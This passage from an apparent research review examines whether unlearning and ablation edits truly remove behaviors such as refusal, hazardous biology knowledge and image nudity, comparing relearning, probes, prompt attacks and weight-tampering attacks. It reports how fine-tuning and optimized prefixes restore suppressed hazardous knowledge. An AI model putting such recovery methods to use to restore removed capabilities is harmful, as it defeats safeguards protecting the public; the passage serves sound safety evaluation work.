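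This is some of the clearest evidence that an ablated behavior can return under ordinary fine-tuning, though the data occasionally rewarded the behavior. When the researchers instead trained the ablated models by reinforcement learning on another dataset that rewarded refusals much less often, the refusal rate stayed at 7%.

Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited weight matrices wrote along the refusal direction. After the first kind of fine-tuning, only about 1% of the lost strength had returned. They conclude that the models worked around the edit instead of reversing it.

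That conclusion is plausible, but a small change in the weights can have a large effect if it responds to the right input. In an invented example, the weights writing along the refusal direction originally had a length of 10, of which only 0.1 responded to the feature that marks a request as harmful. Fine-tuning could restore that response with new weights of length 0.1, or 1% of the original. The new weights would be almost perpendicular to the old ones, as Glass and colleagues observed. The model would then be refusing along the ablated direction again, so that component would have regrown even though the edit looked intact.

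Repeating the ablation would help decide between these explanations. If it lowered the refusal rate from 61% to 10%, $R$ would be 51/55, or 0.93, and the old direction would account for nearly all of the recovery. If the rate fell only to 55%, $R$ would be 0.11. Glass and colleagues expect something like the second result but did not test it.

The repeated ablation also needs a control, because it might damage whatever has replaced the old mechanism. Ablating other components of similar size would show how much of the drop in the behavior is specific to the old site. If the behavior survives the repeated ablation, it may have moved to a new direction, as refusal did in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can then search the retrained model for the new location, for example with the conditional co-ablation that Gong and colleagues used to find backups.

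Researchers can also compare the mechanisms directly. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* cites as evidence of regrowth that a head's attention pattern and its place in the circuit had returned to their original form. Such a comparison can identify what the head does, and ablating the head again tests whether the behavior depends on it.

### Probes and parameter traces

Instead of waiting for a behavior to return, researchers can look inside the edited model for what remains. A successful probe shows that the activations still carry the removed information, but not that the model uses it. In a toy model with two activations, let the output be

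$$y = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2, \qquad w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 0 .$$

If $h_2$ encodes an athlete's sport, a probe can read the sport from it perfectly, even though changing $h_2$ doesn't affect the output. INSEP produced a real example, a direction that still separated harmful requests from harmless ones but hardly affected refusal.

Unused information can still make an edit less durable. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $h_2$, so fine-tuning can start using the stored sport at the first step. A model that had lost $h_2$ as well would have to learn each athlete's sport from the data.

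A failed probe is weak evidence of removal, because weights can hold information that doesn't show up in the activations for a given prompt. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on models edited with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

Other researchers look for traces of the behavior in the weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) describes one such method, ConceptVectors by Hong and colleagues, as a study of localized traces of specific concepts. The vectors that promote toxic words in GPT-2 are a trace of this kind, and they survived DPO. A trace suggests that the behavior was suppressed rather than removed, but only an intervention, such as amplifying the neurons that use the trace, can show that it still affects the output.

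After pruning, researchers can look for similar information outside the pruned weights, since pruning sets those weights to zero. If a probe or a search of the remaining weights finds some, they could remove that too and measure savings again. A large drop in savings, without a loss of general ability, would show that this information had been helping the model relearn.

### Attacks on prompts, activations and weights

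Researchers often test prompts and retraining on different models, which makes it hard to tell whether one kind of test predicts the results of the other. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested both on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. Eight unlearning methods, each sampled at eight stages of training, produced 64 of the versions, and the last was a published model. The paper used five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, pruning it or fine-tuning it.

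The table gives results for the best version from five of the methods. The questions had four options, and MT-Bench measures conversational ability.

| Biology questions answered correctly (%) | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
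| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Testing only with prompts would overstate the success of RR, which changes how the model internally represents the unwanted material. Accuracy stayed close to chance under the best prompt attack, but tampering restored nearly all of the original accuracy. Fine-tuning needed at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR was resistant, and TAR models were barely fluent.

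Tampering attacks also help predict how a model will respond to new prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that it kept secret from the researchers outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks.

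These figures support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might extract, but they are weaker evidence about what the edits left behind. The stronger fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so some of the gain may come from new learning, and there was no comparison model that had never been taught the material. All 65 models also derive from one original, and versions made with the same method resemble one another. In a smaller experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, the researchers found no clear evidence that the success of tampering correlated with the success of prompt attacks.

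Prompt attacks can also supply information. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorized a biology test, then optimized a prefix against that model using seven of the questions. Adding the prefix to the same questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B from 39.9% to 53.8%. They also estimate that a 100-token prefix can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers needed to match a published attack's 55% score on nearly 1,300 questions.

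The estimate shows only how much a prefix could hold. The published attack optimized its prefix on fewer than ten questions, so it had little chance to encode the answers to the rest. But the experiment shows that an optimized prompt can raise scores without reversing any edit. Running the same attack on a model that was never taught the material would show how much of the gain to discount, as with relearning. The answer format matters here too, since an optimized prefix gave 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote out the answer.

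An evaluation should also include attacks tailored to the edit, since fixed prompts can miss weaknesses that adaptive ones find. *TamperBench* (2026) combines several kinds of tampering in one toolkit and measures the model's harmfulness and general ability after each attack.

### Ruling out general damage

TAR illustrates a problem that affects every test so far. A model that can hardly write a sentence will not recite removed facts, and a few steps of training may not repair it. Ataee and Triantafillou built TRIAGE partly to identify such models. It measures how sensitive a model's loss is to each weight, before and after an edit. For a set of texts $C$, the sensitivity of weight $i$ and the overall shift are

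$$F_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2, \qquad \text{shift} = \frac{\lVert F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}\rVert}{\lVert F_{\text{before}}\rVert}.$$

They calculate the shift separately for the unwanted material, for neighboring subjects that the model should keep, and for general text. They then gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same relearning test on hazardous biology and computer security:

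| Unlearning methods | Shift on unwanted material (%) | Shift on general text (%) | Accuracy regained by relearning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Up to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1 to 7.6 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8 to 14.2 | 11.4 to 15.3 | 0 to 1.2 |

The first and last groups both regained almost nothing. The methods in the first group had barely changed the model, so there was nothing to regain, while those in the last group had ruined it. A test of relearning alone would make the ruined models look the most durable.

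Across the 11 models, a larger shift on the unwanted material went with more recovery (a rank correlation of $\rho = 0.65$). Much of this correlation may reflect the difference between edits that had an effect and edits that did not, because relearning can restore only what an edit took away, and the first group had lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The correlation therefore doesn't show that deeper changes are less durable. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a shift could reflect removal, suppression or rerouting, so its size doesn't show which one occurred.

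Tests on general text can also miss damage to neighboring subjects. DPO changed the model's sensitivity by 0.2% on general text but by 17.8% on neighboring subjects, where accuracy also fell by 6.6%. The 17.8% shift was more than twice the shift on the material DPO was supposed to remove. Across methods, internal and behavioral measures of how well an edit spared neighboring subjects were essentially uncorrelated, so neither can replace the other.

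A further control would be to teach the edited model something new. Suppose that it needs 400 examples to relearn the removed behavior, the same as the naive model, which gives savings of 0. If it also needs 1,600 examples to learn an unrelated skill that takes the naive model 400, the edit has made it a slow learner in general. Relative to its own usual pace, it relearned the removed behavior four times as fast as expected. Correcting for this gives savings of

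$$1 - \frac{400/400}{1600/400} = 0.75,$$

so much of the behavior probably survived behind the damage. These numbers are invented, and the correction assumes that the damage slows all learning equally, but the control would guard against mistaking a sluggish model for a clean one.

### Grading the depth of removal

An attack's success rate depends on the attack. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tries to measure depth of removal from the model itself, using image generators that researchers had edited to stop producing certain objects or nudity. These generators turn random noise into an image over many steps. If $P(E)$ is the probability that the edited model produces the concept, its barrier is

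$$\mathcal{B}(E) = -\log P(E).$$

Sampling could take too long when $P(E)$ is tiny, so the method nudges the generator at each step until two separate image classifiers detect the concept. It searches for the nudges $u_t$ that minimize $\tfrac12\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t$. In theory, this sum equals the barrier for an ideal set of nudges, so a concept that needs only small nudges is still close to what the model normally produces.

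Zhu compared the estimates with the share of images that contained the concept in 1,500 ordinary samples from each model. The results for nudity were:

| Method | Estimated barrier | Images flagged as nudity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SLD (steers the generator while it runs) | Near 0 | 85.5 |
| UCE (edits attention weights) | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| ESD (fine-tunes the model) | 75.5 | 9.8 |
| RECE (edits attention weights more thoroughly) | 224.5 | 1.4 |

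Across 18 combinations of concept and method, higher barriers were associated with fewer flagged images (rank correlation −0.76). SLD, which leaves the weights unchanged, produced flagged images 88.2% of the time, almost as often as the unedited model. Its rate was only 14.1% on a standard set of less explicit prompts, so testing on that set alone would have missed the problem.

Only the ranking of the estimates is meaningful. If the estimate for ESD were a true negative log-probability, nudity would appear about once in $10^{33}$ images, but it appears about once in ten. The estimates also shrink when the search runs for longer. The measure applies to a model with fixed weights, so it measures how deeply an edit suppresses a concept in ordinary use, not whether the concept returns after retraining. Adapting it to language models would require a way to recognize the removed behavior automatically,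 which is harder for a skill than for a picture of a church.

### Reading the results together

Each test leaves open some explanation that another test can rule out, so the pattern of results across tests is more informative than any single score. In this table, "naive" means a comparable model that never had the behavior.

| Verdict | Attacks and relearning | Original ablation repeated after recovery | General ability |
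|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, as far as the tests go | Prompts and tampering recover no more than from the naive model; savings near 0 at every score | Uninformative, because any return is new learning | Intact; learns new skills at the usual pace |
| Suppressed | Prompts or changes to activations bring the behavior back, held-out facts return, or savings are high | Not needed for this verdict | Intact |
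| Rerouted | The behavior returns more easily than in the naive model | The behavior survives | Intact |
| Regrown | The behavior returns more easily than in the naive model | The behavior disappears, but ablating similar components elsewhere has little effect | Intact |
| Broken | Little or nothing returns | Uninformative | Poor, or slow to learn anything |

Some verdicts can apply together. "Suppressed" describes the edited model before recovery, and "rerouted" and "regrown" describe how the behavior came back. A single recovery may involve both rerouting and regrowth. A damaged model may also retain much of the behavior, as in the slow-learner example.

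The verdict of removal has to stay provisional. If $A$ is the set of attacks that researchers tried and $r(a)$ is how much of the behavior attack $a$ recovers, then

$$\max_{a \in A} r(a) \;\le\; \sup_{\text{all } a} r(a).$$

Adding failed attacks to $A$ does not change the left side or set an upper bound on the right. Random sampling can bound a behavior's rate only for a fixed distribution of prompts. If the behavior never appears in 1,500 random samples, its rate under those conditions is probably below 3/1,500, or 0.2%, but an attacker can choose a prompt that the sampling would almost never produce.

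*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that even unlimited prompting of a fixed model cannot certify how it will behave after its weights change. Relearning tests do examine changed weights, but each covers only one choice of data, learning rate and training length. Requiring that the behavior never return under any possible training run would be too strict, because enough training can teach it to a naive model, one that never had it. Researchers can therefore support a claim of removal only by comparing the edited model with a naive one under a stated set of attacks. A single new attack that works on the edited model but not on the naive one would refute the claim.
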